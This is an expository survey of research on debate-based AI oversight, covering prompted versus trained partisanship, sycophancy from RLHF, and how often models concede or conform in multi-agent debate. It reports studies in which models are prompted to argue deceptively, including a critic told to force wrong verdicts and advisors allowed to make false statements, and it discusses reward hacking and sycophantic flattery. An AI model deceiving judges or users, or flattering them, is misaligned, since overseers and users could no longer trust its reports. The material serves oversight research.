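# Prompted and trained partisanship in language model debaters and critics

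## Debaters, critics and judges, and two ways to give a model a side

In some AI safety research, one language model argues for an answer, another argues against it, and a person or a weaker model decides which to believe. This method relies on partisanship, which means arguing consistently for one side whatever the evidence for the other. A developer can try to make a model partisan by instructing it in the prompt (the text it receives before it responds) or by training it with a reward for convincing the judge. These two approaches may not produce the same kind of opponent.

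### Debate as a training game

The proposal goes back to *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). People can train a model by rewarding good answers only if they can recognise them, which they often can't do for a very long proof or a complicated plan. The paper therefore suggested having a second model point out flaws, letting the first reply, and asking a human to judge only the argument.

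In the simplest version, two agents receive the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, Bob proposes Bali, Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle the last disputed point, not survey every destination. The method depends on the empirical claim that, in this game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

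Irving and colleagues supported the idea with an analogy from complexity theory. A judge who can run only quick checks can settle any problem in the class NP by checking a proposed answer directly. With perfect players and a long enough debate, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and almost certainly much more. They noted that this is only an analogy, since real judges are people and real players are imperfect.

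All this describes a training procedure. The agents learn by self-play, in which a model plays against a copy of itself, much as Go programs do. After training, the model can answer the question without a debate. Much of the later work with language models skips this training. It instructs two copies of an existing model to disagree and measures whether a judge benefits. That can teach us about judges, but a model that hasn't been trained through debate may be a poor stand-in for one that has.

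Unlike lawyers in court, players in the 2018 proposal choose what to argue for, and may even argue for the same thing, so nobody has to lie. But once players commit to an answer, they have to stay with it. If Alice proposes Alaska, Bob replies with Bali, and Alice then switches to Hawaii, Bob should win, because Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska. Irving and colleagues admitted that this rule is unnatural compared with human conversation, where both sides learn as they go.

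In their one experiment, two programs argued about which handwritten digit an image showed, one for the true digit and one for a false one, while the judge saw only six pixels that the players had picked. The honest player won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to name its false digit in advance, and 74.4% when the liar could switch between false digits. The results suggest that an opponent is easier to check when it has to hold one position, but they are weak evidence about today's models because the players had no language and chose their moves by search.

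### What each role sees and writes

Suppose a haulier wants to know whether a 12-tonne lorry may cross an old bridge. The evidence is a forty-page engineering report, which the judge has not read. Page 3 gives a limit of 15 tonnes, but page 31 records that inspectors later lowered it to 10.

In a debate, two models read the whole report and each defends an answer. One argues that the lorry may cross, quoting page 3, and the other argues that it may not, quoting page 31. The judge sees the question, the two speeches and the quotations, and sides with the second debater.

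A critic receives a question and another model's finished answer, say "Yes, the limit is 15 tonnes", and writes a short comment on it, for example that the answer overlooks page 31. The judge then rules on that one answer. The critic's position is lopsided in a way that a debater's is not, because a critic has no true case to make against a correct answer.

A coin toss assigns a consultant the answer "yes", and the consultant writes a persuasive paragraph about page 3. It has no incentive to mention page 31, and it has no opponent who would. The judge may ask questions but would have to guess which one would bring up page 31.

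*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the consultant as a comparison for debate. The experts were people, many of them from New York University's debate team, who could read science-fiction stories that the judges could not. A debater could write 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 of certified quotations from the story. The consultant had twice that space and argued for the correct answer half the time. Judges reached the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Michael and colleagues meant consultancy to represent a worst case of ordinary training on human feedback, in which a person who cannot check the facts evaluates a single expert who may not be honest.

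*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, gives a recent example of the critic. One player, Alice, solved competition-style mathematics problems, and a second, Bob, criticised her solution within a limit of 50 to 150 words, depending on the run. A smaller model then judged whether Alice's final answer was right. Both players also reasoned in a private section that neither the judge nor the other player could see, so Bob could conclude there that a solution was correct and attack it anyway.

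### A line in the prompt, a reward for winning

The first way to give a model a side is to assign it one in a few sentences of instructions. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the instructions tell the consultant that it will defend one of two statements for three rounds, in at most 100 words a time, and add: "Your goal is to persuade the judge that the statement you're defending is correct". The instructions don't change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how it responds. If the developer deletes the instructions, the model no longer has a side. A side or task that a model holds only through such text is a prompted role.

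The second way is to train the role into the model's weights. The model writes many arguments, the judge decides which ones win, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that arguments like the winners become more likely. Nobody has to describe what a good opponent does, because the judge's verdicts set the standard, including any mistaken ones.

Best-of-N sampling falls between prompting and training. The developer draws N arguments from a model and keeps the one the judge scores highest. This shifts the output towards the judge's preferences, as training would, but without changing the model's weights.

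A payoff described only in the prompt is an instruction rather than training, because it does not change the model's weights. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) reports an experiment in which groups of models discussed a question and were told to maximise a payoff for correct answers. The researchers hoped this would stop the models from abandoning right answers for wrong ones after reading each other's arguments, but the number of such switches did not appear to fall.

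Most systems that train debaters also prompt them. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, gave each debater an answer to defend in its prompt, trained it on transcripts of earlier debates by people and by GPT-4, and then trained it on its own debates to raise its chance of winning. In the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a single set of weights plays both Alice and Bob, and only the prompt determines which. Training in this setup can't simply make the model hostile, because the same weights must defend a solution in one game and attack one in the next. At most, it can teach the model how to behave when the prompt casts it as Bob.

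### Side, effort and concession

After its opponent quotes page 31, the debater defending "yes" on the bridge might write that page 3 does give 15 tonnes, although page 31 deserves some attention. It would then be keeping its side but making very little effort to defend it. It might instead insist that the lower limit applied only during repairs, which is a vigorous defence and possibly an invention. Or it might write that its opponent is right, which is a concession, meaning an explicit admission that the other side is correct or a switch to that side.

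People often combine these into one judgment about whether a model "argues well", and the usual measures make this more likely. Win rate, the share of debates in which the judge picks a debater's side, can be low because the model argued weakly, because it conceded, or because its side was hopeless. Role fidelity, the share of outputs that keep to the assigned side, falls when the model concedes but not when it defends its side half-heartedly.

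A prompt can set a critic's side, its permission to lie and its effort separately, as the instructions that Kenton and colleagues wrote for their critic, Bob, show. In the "Honest Broker" version, Bob should explain the error that matters if Alice's solution is wrong and confirm the solution if it is right. The "Incentive-Aligned" version asks him for the strongest possible evidence against Alice. If he finds no error, he should still not suggest that she is correct, and should point the judge to the part of the solution that most needs checking. The two critics have nearly the same job when the solution is wrong, but when it is correct the first must concede and the second must not. In a third version, a stress test, Bob must bring about the wrong verdict, so he attacks good solutions and defends bad ones. This critic is allowed to lie and strongly encouraged to try hard, but it has no fixed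 side.

The side a model defends can also affect how well it argues. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) compares models defending positions they had chosen with models defending the remaining position, and finds that they are more persuasive when the position matches their prior view. So two debaters with identical instructions may not be equally persuasive.

A concession can inform the judge. In the 2018 game, for example, a player resigns when it has no hope of changing the judge's mind with another statement. But a critic may also concede for reasons unrelated to the answer, such as politeness. A judge who assumes that the critic looked hard and found nothing will then take the concession as evidence that a wrong answer is right.

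### Why assistant training might get in the way

Irving and colleagues worried that human players might be honest by inclination, and recommended assigning sides at random to force one of them to lie. They expected machine players to have less of this problem. But the language models that researchers now use as debaters have usually been trained as assistants, which may have given them inclinations too.

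Sycophancy, a tendency to agree with whoever the model is talking to, matters most here. Developers commonly train assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the assistant learns to produce responses that the second model scores highly. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found sycophancy in all five assistants tested, and found that people were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's views.

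Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when such a preference grows in training. Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and let p be the share of the model's responses that endorse it. Under light training pressure of strength β, that share changes by roughly

β × p(1 − p) × (average reward for endorsing − average reward for correcting).

If agreement earns even slightly more reward on average, training produces more of it. This effect is very small for a model that already corrects the user almost every time. Under heavier optimization pressure, the averages matter less, and a few agreeable responses with very high scores can be enough to increase agreement.

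The size of the gap in reward depends on whose judgments one collects. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large sets of human comparisons, separating agreement with users who are right from agreement with users who are wrong. The preferred response was the more agreeable one more often than the less agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, though ties were the most common outcome in all three sets. The margin was often widest where the user's claim was valid. On invalid claims about morals or relationships, it was 23.4 points in one dataset and slightly negative in another. These results weaken the simple account in which human raters teach models to flatter. Other signals can also teach flattery. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* gives the company's early assessment that a new reward based on users'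 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have helped to make a 2025 update of ChatGPT sycophantic.

For a debater, the most relevant symptom is dropping a stated answer when the user objects. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured this in 13 versions of open models, from before assistant training to release. The behavior was largely absent before that training and present in every version after it. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of the trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. A debater faces roughly this kind of objection from its opponent every round.

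*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) suggests that a model's habit of agreeing with users can carry over to opponents, though it need not. In systems where several models discussed a question, agreeableness led to premature consensus and to lower accuracy than a single model achieved. Judges can be too agreeable as well. When Arnesen and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo as a judge without further training, it sided with the consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time.

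The problem may be smaller than this implies. Parikh (2026), in *Conduct Under Pressure*, tested 60 models from 13 vendors in conversations where a user insists, begs or flatters, and found that newer models give in less, so results from the models of 2023 or 2024 may overstate the problem for current ones. Assistant training also rewards following instructions, so a model eager to comply might willingly attack its opponent when the prompt writer tells it to be hostile. Sycophancy alone therefore doesn't determine which way a prompted debater will lean.

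Prompting a model to take a side takes far less work than training it to, but disappointing results from prompted debaters are hard to interpret. To keep two-player training stable, Kenton and colleagues had to cut the learning rate to a quarter, and they needed more steps to reach peak accuracy than with a single player. When Michael and colleagues replaced their human experts with a prompted GPT-4, debate no longer did better than consultancy. They thought that the model might lack people's skill at arguing and deceiving, or that they had not worked hard enough on its prompt. The comparison alone can't show whether debate failed to help the judges or GPT-4 was a weak debater.

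## Setting the strength of opposition by instruction

A designer can ask one model to oppose another, and can make the request stronger or weaker by changing a few words. Some designers describe a temperament, some set a quota for agreement, and some add an agent whose only job is to object. Most of this work comes from research on multi-agent debate, in which several models answer the same question, read one another's answers and then answer again. The aim is a more accurate group answer, and designers usually don't assign the models sides.

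### Eight levels of agreeableness

*Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, a 2025 study from AWS AI Labs and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, contains the most systematic test of setting opposition by instruction. The researchers wrote system prompts for debaters at eight levels of sycophancy. At level 1, the agent should put accuracy and honesty first, even if that means disagreeing with the other agent. At level 5, it should look for common ground while staying generally accurate. The level 8 prompt includes the lines "You are a sycophantic assistant. Your primary goal is to please other agents."

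The researchers call the low end of the scale the troublemaker and the high end the peacemaker. The scale runs from honesty to flattery, and no level tells the agent to object for the sake of objecting, so "troublemaker" is a slightly misleading name.

They ran the prompts on two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and Meta's Llama 3.3-70B, in teams of two and three. The multiple-choice questions were 1,000 from MMLU Pro, which covers hard academic subjects, and the validation set of CommonsenseQA, which covers everyday reasoning. Each agent first answered alone. It then saw the other agents' answers and reasons, which the prompt described as additional advice, and answered again over five rounds in at most 100 words each time. Some teams had no judge, so the result came from the agents' final answers. In others, a judge model read the exchange and had to pick one of the debaters' answers.

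### The disagreement collapse rate

Discussion has the most to offer when the agents start out disagreeing and at least one of them is right. The researchers call this positive disagreement. Their main measure, the disagreement collapse rate (DCR), is the share of such cases in which the team fails to get everyone to the right answer:

DCR = (questions that start in positive disagreement and do not end with every agent right) ÷ (questions that start in positive disagreement)

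Suppose two agents answer 200 questions, and on 50 of them exactly one agent starts with the right answer. After five rounds, both agents are right on 20 of the 50, both are wrong on 18, and only one is right on the other 12. The DCR is (18 + 12) ÷ 50, or 60%.

The 18 cases are collapses in the ordinary sense, since the agent that was right gave up its answer. In the other 12, neither agent changed its answer, but they count equally against the team. Two agents that never changed an answer would have a DCR of 100%, so a high DCR doesn't show by itself that the agents were too agreeable. With a judge, the measure is simpler, because it is just how often the judge picks a wrong answer when a right one was available.

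The table gives the collapse rates from *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* for teams with no temperament prompt.

| Team | MMLU Pro, no judge | MMLU Pro, judge | CommonsenseQA, no judge | CommonsenseQA, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen | 62.7% | 45.8% | 81.7% | 41.3% |
| Two Llama | 62.1% | 36.8% | 86.4% | 41.2% |
| One Qwen, one Llama | 55.3% | 41.6% | 80.4% | 35.5% |
| Three Qwen | 31.7% | 36.4% | 43.4% | 50.0% |
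| Three Llama | 36.6% | 31.3% | 49.4% | 38.9% |
| Two Qwen, one Llama | 27.5% | 36.8% | 43.3% | 59.1% |
| One Qwen, two Llama | 33.3% | 51.3% | 51.6% | 50.0% |

Pairs without a judge did worst. Adding a judge or a third agent helped them a lot, but adding a judge to a team of three often raised the collapse rate. Pairs without a judge also gained almost nothing from talking. Two Qwen agents scored 66.6% on MMLU Pro, against 66.5% for one alone, and about two points less than one alone on CommonsenseQA.

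These percentages describe a small part of the data. In the same-model pairs on MMLU Pro, collapses occurred on about 10% of all questions. At a collapse rate of about 62%, this implies that a useful disagreement arose on only about one question in six. A temperament prompt can have little effect on the other questions.

To test whether sycophancy caused the collapses, the researchers had another model, GPT-5-mini, score each agent for it from 0 to 100. On CommonsenseQA, the score correlated strongly (0.90) with how often agents abandoned right answers. But the scoring instructions list changing an answer to match others without independent reasoning as a sign of sycophancy, so the two measures partly overlap.

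### Mixing the levels

The researchers then tried every combination of levels, including no prompt at all, which made 45 combinations for two copies of one model and 81 for a Qwen–Llama pair. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy for two Qwen agents ranged from 81.98%, when both were peacemakers, to 83.87%, compared with 83.62% with no prompt. The best combination therefore got three more of the 1,221 questions right than the pair with no prompt, and the researchers had picked it from the 45 using those same questions. Accuracy varied more for the Qwen–Llama pair, from 78.95% to 82.06%, compared with 81.00% with no prompt. The widest gap between the best and worst combinations was 5.9 percentage points, in a Llama–Qwen debate on MMLU Pro.

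The researchers conclude that uniformly agreeable teams do worst and that a mix of peacemakers and troublemakers does best. The evidence for the first claim is fairly consistent, but the second holds only for some teams. A team of one Llama and two Qwen agents did best on CommonsenseQA with one peacemaker among troublemakers, whereas the Qwen–Llama pair did best with two troublemakers. Because the gains were small, it seems safer to say that prompts that ask for flattery can easily make a team worse, and that prompts rarely make a team much better.

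Changing the judge's temperament over the same eight levels made little difference, perhaps because an instruction to agree with the debaters gives a judge no direction when they disagree with each other.

*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) criticises all of these studies for lacking a control that separates the effect of the prompt's structure from the effect of what the other agents wrote. A model may change its answer just because the question is repeated with more text around it. Without a condition that replaces the other agents' messages with irrelevant text, it is hard to know how much of the change is due to social pressure.

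### Earlier scales that disagree about the best level

Two studies from 2023 had already tried to grade disagreement, and they seem to contradict each other. In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) had one GPT-3.5 debater answer, told a second that it disagreed and had it respond, and had a judge decide when to stop. They wrote four versions of the shared instructions, called levels of "tit for tat". One version required full consensus on every point. Another called for mostly disagreement. The default said that the debaters didn't have to fully agree, since the aim was to find the correct answer. The last version forbade any consensus.

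Liang and colleagues compared the four versions on 200 Chinese sentences that are easy to mistranslate. One literally says that an army "ate up" an enemy division, meaning that the army destroyed the division. Good translations required asking for some disagreement, but the version that forbade consensus, under which the debaters disagreed 98.8% of the time, did not produce the best ones. The researchers suspected that constant disagreement had turned the debate into a contest.

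Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023), in *Should we be going MAD?*, rebuilt the same system with GPT-3.5 and found that its second debater, the "devil", made the final answers less accurate than the first debater's opening answers. They then added a sentence to the devil's prompt telling it to agree with the other agents X% of the time, and varied X. This improved accuracy on a set of 376 medical licensing questions by about 15%. With X at 90, the system went from the worst method they compared on the medical benchmark MedQA to the best. On trick arithmetic questions, strong disagreement worked better instead.

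A little algebra accounts for much of the conflict. Say the first debater is right on a share p of the questions. Opposition corrects a wrong answer with probability g and spoils a right one with probability f. Accuracy then changes by

g(1 − p) − f·p,

which is positive only if p is below g ÷ (g + f). If an objection is as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, it helps only when the first debater is wrong more than half the time. Liang and colleagues chose tasks on which the intuitive answer is usually wrong, and GPT-3.5 alone got only 26% of their arithmetic questions right. On the medical sets that Smit and colleagues used, a single agent got 60% or more right, so a devil that always objects has more good answers to spoil.

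Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, ran a similar test with newer models. Each team had two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model, which spoke last. Across ten such combinations, they used prompts to make either the strong model or the weak models more or less agreeable. Making the strong model less agreeable raised the share of initial disagreements it won by 9.55 percentage points and the team's accuracy by 1.64 points. Making the weak models less agreeable lowered accuracy by 2.42 points. Making the strong model more agreeable had the largest effect on accuracy, lowering it by 5.13 points.

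When Xu and colleagues prompted the strong model to be disagreeable and the weak ones to be agreeable, the strong model won more disagreements than when only it was prompted, but accuracy was slightly lower. Speaking order mattered at least as much as personality. With no personality prompts, moving the strong model from last to first raised accuracy by 2.34 points.

The numerical settings don't always transfer. The 90% instruction that Smit and colleagues tuned on GPT-3.5 also worked on GPT-4, but not on the open model Mixtral 8x7B. The instruction barely affected ChatEval, one of the debate systems they tried.

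### Where instructions stop working

An instruction to disagree can only bring out a disagreement that the agent has. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, separated the two by asking each agent for a public answer and, in an isolated query, for one that nobody else would see. They then defined three rates:

- c, the withholding rate, is how often an agent that privately disagrees with the visible majority states the majority's answer anyway.
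- a is how often an agent that does so also changes its private answer.
- γ is the net rate at which agents that see dissent move towards the right answer.

In their model, a minority that is right grows only if the correction from voiced dissent outweighs the loss from withheld dissent, that is, if (1 − c)γ is greater than c·a. The critical withholding rate is therefore

c* = γ ÷ (γ + a).

With invented values of γ = 0.2 and a = 0.3, c* is 0.4, so a team whose agents hide more than 40% of their disagreements would not recover from a mistaken consensus.

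Across nine models, an instruction to answer honestly lowered the rate at which agents withheld dissent, and an instruction to value cohesion raised it. Discussion helped less the further a team was above its critical rate. Models that reason before answering withheld less dissent but stayed above the critical rate under every instruction, because their private answers moved so readily to the majority's. In a follow-up with four models, the researchers prevented agents from withholding dissent. This helped only GPT-4o-mini, whose public and private answers had differed. The other three had already been stating their private answers.

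The prompts may also come too late. *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading* (2026) describes four agents that proposed investment portfolios, criticised one another and revised over five rounds. An automatic controller adjusted the agreeableness setting in their prompts according to how similar the portfolios had become. The controller made little practical difference, because most of the convergence happened at the first revision, before it could act. The agents started with between 10% and 50% of their money in cash and ended with between 55% and 61%, and even aggressive instructions against converging didn't prevent this. Shorter debates preserved more variety.

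Pitre, Ramakrishnan and Wang (2025), in *CONSENSAGENT*, got better results with a system that rewrites prompts during the discussion in response to how the agents behave. It improved accuracy on six reasoning benchmarks. Part of the reason may be that those benchmarks, unlike a portfolio, have right answers, but nobody has tested the two systems on the same task.

### Adding a dissenter

Designers can also leave the existing agents unchanged and add one that disagrees. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adapted Solomon Asch's experiment in which people gave obviously wrong answers after hearing a group do so. A model was asked a question it had previously answered correctly, after up to nine scripted participants had all given the same wrong answer. The more participants, the more often the model went along with them.

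Adding a devil's advocate, one more participant who gave a different wrong answer, reduced conformity markedly in Llama 3 and Gemma 2, and less in Mistral and Qwen2, which had conformed less to begin with. A second wrong answer also reduced agreement with a single mistaken user. The assistant version of Llama 3 8B agreed 25.2% of the time when the user insisted on one wrong answer to a trivia question, and 12.4% of the time when the user offered two.

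This devil's advocate breaks the group's unanimity with a line of text that is wrong and gives no argument, which suggests that models respond partly to unanimity itself and not only to reasons. Zhu and colleagues also found that models conformed less after instruction training than before it, which seems to conflict with the idea that such training makes models agreeable. But a model without that training may just be continuing a repeated pattern in the text, so agreement before and after training may have different causes.

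*Silence is Not Consensus* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Catfish Agent" that argues with the other agents in a simulated medical team when they settle on a diagnosis without discussing it. Wang, Yan and colleagues call this silent agreement. On hard questions from two medical benchmarks, it occurred in 61% to 89% of cases with existing multi-agent systems. The Catfish Agent's challenges range from a gentle prompt to a direct attack on the group's reasoning, depending on how quickly the group is converging.

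With GPT-4o on the MedQA questions, adding the dissenting agent raised accuracy from 36% to 50% and cut silent agreement from 61.8% to 17.1% of medium-difficulty cases. Without the adjustable tone, the figures were 45% and 23.3%, so most of the benefit came from having a dissenter. The silent-agreement figures are based on 30 to 43 cases per version, and the cases differed between versions because the system itself decides which questions count as medium difficulty. The effect of tone is therefore particularly uncertain.

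### Disagreeable agents without a side

None of these agents has a position it must defend. Suppose two agents with the level 1 prompt read the engineering report on the old bridge. If both notice page 31, both answer that the lorry may not cross, and the discussion ends without either agent testing the case for crossing. If one starts with "yes" and then reads about page 31, its instructions call for it to change its answer. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* would count that change as a success, but for a debater assigned to argue "yes" it would be a concession.

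The Catfish Agent has the same freedom. In one published example, a patient with diabetes and kidney disease needs a medication change. The agent, acting as a kidney specialist, objects that the team's plan leaves her blood pressure too high and proposes adding a different drug, and the team agrees. A second team then returns to one of the original options. The agent chooses not to intervene this time, and that team's decision leaves out its proposal. This is acceptable for an agent meant to stop a group from agreeing too fast, but a partisan would have kept arguing.

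A debater can also be agreeable in manner and still partisan. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses an inserted prompt to make a debater seek agreement. The prompt instructs the debater to mirror the other party's framing and avoid contradicting them directly, in order to "maximize the chance they adopt your position and reach consensus quickly". A debater could follow all of this without giving up its side. The experiments on temperament don't vary manner and side separately, so they can't show whether making an advocate more disagreeable would make it hold its assigned position longer.

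## How often prompted opponents concede

Published figures for how often language models abandon an answer in debate range from about 4% to more than 80%. Much of this spread comes from differences in what researchers counted, and most of the figures are for agents that had no side to defend.

The bridge question helps to separate three events that people tend to lump together as a model "changing its mind". A flip is any change of answer, whatever the cause. For example, an agent might answer that the lorry may not cross, then answer that it may when asked again. Conformity is a change towards other agents' answers that the agent would not have made without them. An agent conforms if it keeps its "no" when it reconsiders alone, but says "yes" after learning that two other agents said "yes". A debater can concede only if it has an assigned side to give up, so a high flip rate among agents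 without sides doesn't imply that advocates often concede.

### When agents have no side to defend

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, three agents running on small models from 2023 and 2024 answered a question, read one another's reasoning and updated their answers over two rounds. More agents switched from right to wrong than from wrong to right. An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. In a group of two Llama 3.1 8B agents and one Mistral 7B agent, majority-vote accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell from 58.2% before discussion to 50.2% after.

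Promising a payoff for correct answers did not significantly reduce these harmful switches and in many cases increased them. The method was based on a finding in political science that survey respondents give less partisan answers to factual questions when they can earn money for correct ones. It may not have worked here because a survey respondent may already know the right answer and only need an incentive to give it. An unsure agent gets no help from the promise, and it may treat two other agents' agreement as evidence.

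*The Cost of Consensus*, which also tested small models, reports the highest rates. In teams of ten identical agents, agents adopted the most common answer up to 85.5% of the time, and the rate was high even when each agent saw only two others. Debate was no more accurate than having agents revise their answers alone, and it used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes).

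Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, measured how much of this movement would have happened without the other agents. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 questions from MMLU Pro. The researchers kept the 1,040 questions on which the copies disagreed, giving 5,200 agent-question pairs. Each agent then answered again three times, always starting from its original answer: once without seeing anything from the others, once after seeing their answers, and once after seeing their answers and reasoning.

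Agents changed 37.0% of their answers when they reconsidered alone, 46.8% when they saw the others' answers, and 50.6% when they also saw the reasoning. Most of the movement that an observer would see in such a debate therefore also occurs without one. To isolate the effect of the other agents, Hao and colleagues defined a strict-conformity rate:

strict-conformity rate = (pairs that held when the agent reconsidered alone and moved to another agent's answer when it saw the others' answers) ÷ (pairs that held when the agent reconsidered alone)

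This comes to 960 ÷ 3,277, or 29.3%. Other ways of counting the same responses give quite different figures:

| What is counted | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All flips after seeing the others' answers | 2,436 ÷ 5,200 | 46.8% |
| Strict conformity, among pairs that held alone | 960 ÷ 3,277 | 29.3% |
| Strict conformity, among all pairs | 960 ÷ 5,200 | 18.5% |
| Flips after seeing the others' answers, minus flips alone | (2,436 − 1,923) ÷ 5,200 | 9.9 points |

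The last row is the smallest because seeing the other agents' answers sometimes kept an agent from changing its own. In 581 pairs, the agent changed its answer when it reconsidered alone but kept it when it saw the others' answers. Another model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Plus, changed 74.1% of its answers when it reconsidered alone and only 47.8% after it saw the others' answers, so subtracting the first rate from the second would give the other agents a negative influence. At the other extreme, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed only 11.9% of its answers when it reconsidered alone.

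Even the strict rate probably contains some noise. An agent counts as stable if it held its answer in one attempt, but it might have changed its answer in a second. When the researchers asked GPT-4o the same question three times with identical prompts, about 22% of the pairs of responses disagreed.

### Why 37%, 29% and 4% can all be right

In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) reports far less movement. Groups of two or three recent models discussed 50 political and social survey questions that had no correct answers. The models were three from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, and Thinking Machines' Inkling. On every turn, a model received a friendly, neutral or hostile instruction, wrote a reply, reported how far it agreed with the message it was answering, and restated its own choice.

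Models reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies under friendly tone instructions and in 10% to 19% under hostile ones. Yet in the two-member debates they changed their chosen option in only 4.1% to 5.2% of turns, depending on which models were in the group. From 92.2% to 96.6% of final choices matched the initial ones.

Models rarely switched, and most switches came after a model accepted pushback. When one model leaned towards disagreement and the other replied that it strongly agreed with this pushback, the replying model switched every time in two kinds of group and 55% of the time in the third. Only 55 of about 2,000 turns were of this kind, but they produced roughly half of all switches. Including turns in which the model only leaned towards agreement with the pushback raises the share to nearly two thirds. In a few of the remaining switches, the model said that it disagreed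 with the pushback but switched anyway.

Differences in design help explain the gap between these results and those from GPT-4o. Hao and colleagues kept only the questions on which five copies of one model disagreed, about a fifth of the total, and a model is presumably least settled on those. Qian counted turns from every debate, including those in which the models agreed from the start. Even without a tone instruction, the models reported strong agreement with 65% to 92% of the messages they received, so in most turns they had nothing to resist.

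The wording of the request also affects how often a model changes its answer. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to answer the question again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider, in prompts that were otherwise identical.

Stating an answer also seems to make a model stick to it. Qian measured the probability that Qwen3.8-27B assigned to its chosen option before each turn. This was 45.9% when the model had seen only the question and 93.0% at its next turn, when the conversation included its own earlier answer. For Inkling, it rose from 77.7% to 98.7%. After that, the probability barely moved, even when the other model pushed back.

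The rates also use different baselines. The 29% excludes agents that would have changed on their own. The 4% to 5% does not, so the other model's influence on Qian's debaters could be smaller than that rate suggests. The comparison is also between opinion questions and factual ones, and between models from 2026 and one from 2024. These differences may matter as much as any of the others, but no experiment has varied them one at a time.

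None of these rates measures whether the changes were improvements. In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, Li, Liu and Yuen (2026) ran 6,925 debates, each between three copies of one model. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B revised their answers at almost the same rate, about 0.71 and 0.73, but the Llama groups lost 8.5% of their initially correct majorities, against 2.2% for the Sonnet groups. Li and colleagues calculated that keeping every group's first answer would have prevented 251 losses of a correct majority but also 804 corrections. Among the GPT-4o agents that conformed strictly, 349 moved from wrong to right, 295 from right to wrong, and 316 from one wrong answer to another.

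### When the prompt assigns a side

Qian's debaters were free to agree or disagree, except in one additional test. At 300 points in the existing debates, Qian privately instructed the model whose turn it was to oppose the central conclusion of the message it was answering. All 300 replies reported disagreement. Without the instruction, the models had reported strong agreement at 52.3% of the same points. So these models could disagree when instructed to, at least for the single turn tested. The other model changed its choice in 7.7% of these cases, compared with 6.4% without the forced opposition.

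The best evidence on longer exchanges comes from a study of persuasion, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, then discussed five of them with an "advisor" for up to five minutes each. Every question had two possible answers, and the researchers assigned the advisor one of them. They prompted it to persuade the participant as effectively as possible, allowed it to make false statements, and explained that participants had consented to temporary deception. The advisor was OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments, and either GPT-5 or another participant with the same instructions in the fourth.

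During early testing, Jones and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes gave in, so they changed the prompt to reduce this. The rates below are for the revised prompt. Another model labelled each conversation for concession (an explicit reversal) and non-compliance (never arguing for the assigned answer).

| Advocate | Concession | Non-compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Models, all conversations | 4.0% | 3.5% |
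| Models assigned the true answer | 1 of 1,467 | 1.5% |
| Models assigned the false answer | 8.0% | 5.4% |
| People (fourth experiment only) | 6.4% | 9.1% |

Only 30% of the models' non-compliant conversations also contained a concession, because a model that never argues for its side has no position to reverse. Adding the concession and non-compliance rates and subtracting the overlap suggests that models failed to keep their side in about 6.5% of conversations and people in about 12%. Counting only explicit concessions would make both models and people look more reliable than they were.

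When the person initially disagreed with the advisor, models that kept their side persuaded them 71% of the time, while models that conceded persuaded them 8% of the time. Conceding may not explain all of this difference, since a person who argues well is both harder to persuade and more likely to force a concession.

### One question, half the concessions

Of all the models' concessions, 48% came from one question, which asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half the size it reaches on day 10. The correct answer is day 9, one doubling earlier. Of the models that had to defend day 5, 54% conceded. Without this question, the concession rate for false answers would fall from 8.0% to about 4.4%. Eleven of the 30 questions produced no concessions.

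The false answer "day 5" is hard to defend because the model has to explain what happens on days 6 to 9, and each step of the explanation contradicts the claim. A person can notice this without knowing anything about baking. Many other false answers are easier to defend. A model can support a mistaken claim about physics by inventing a principle or a measurement, and a person who doesn't know the subject may have no way to show that it is made up.

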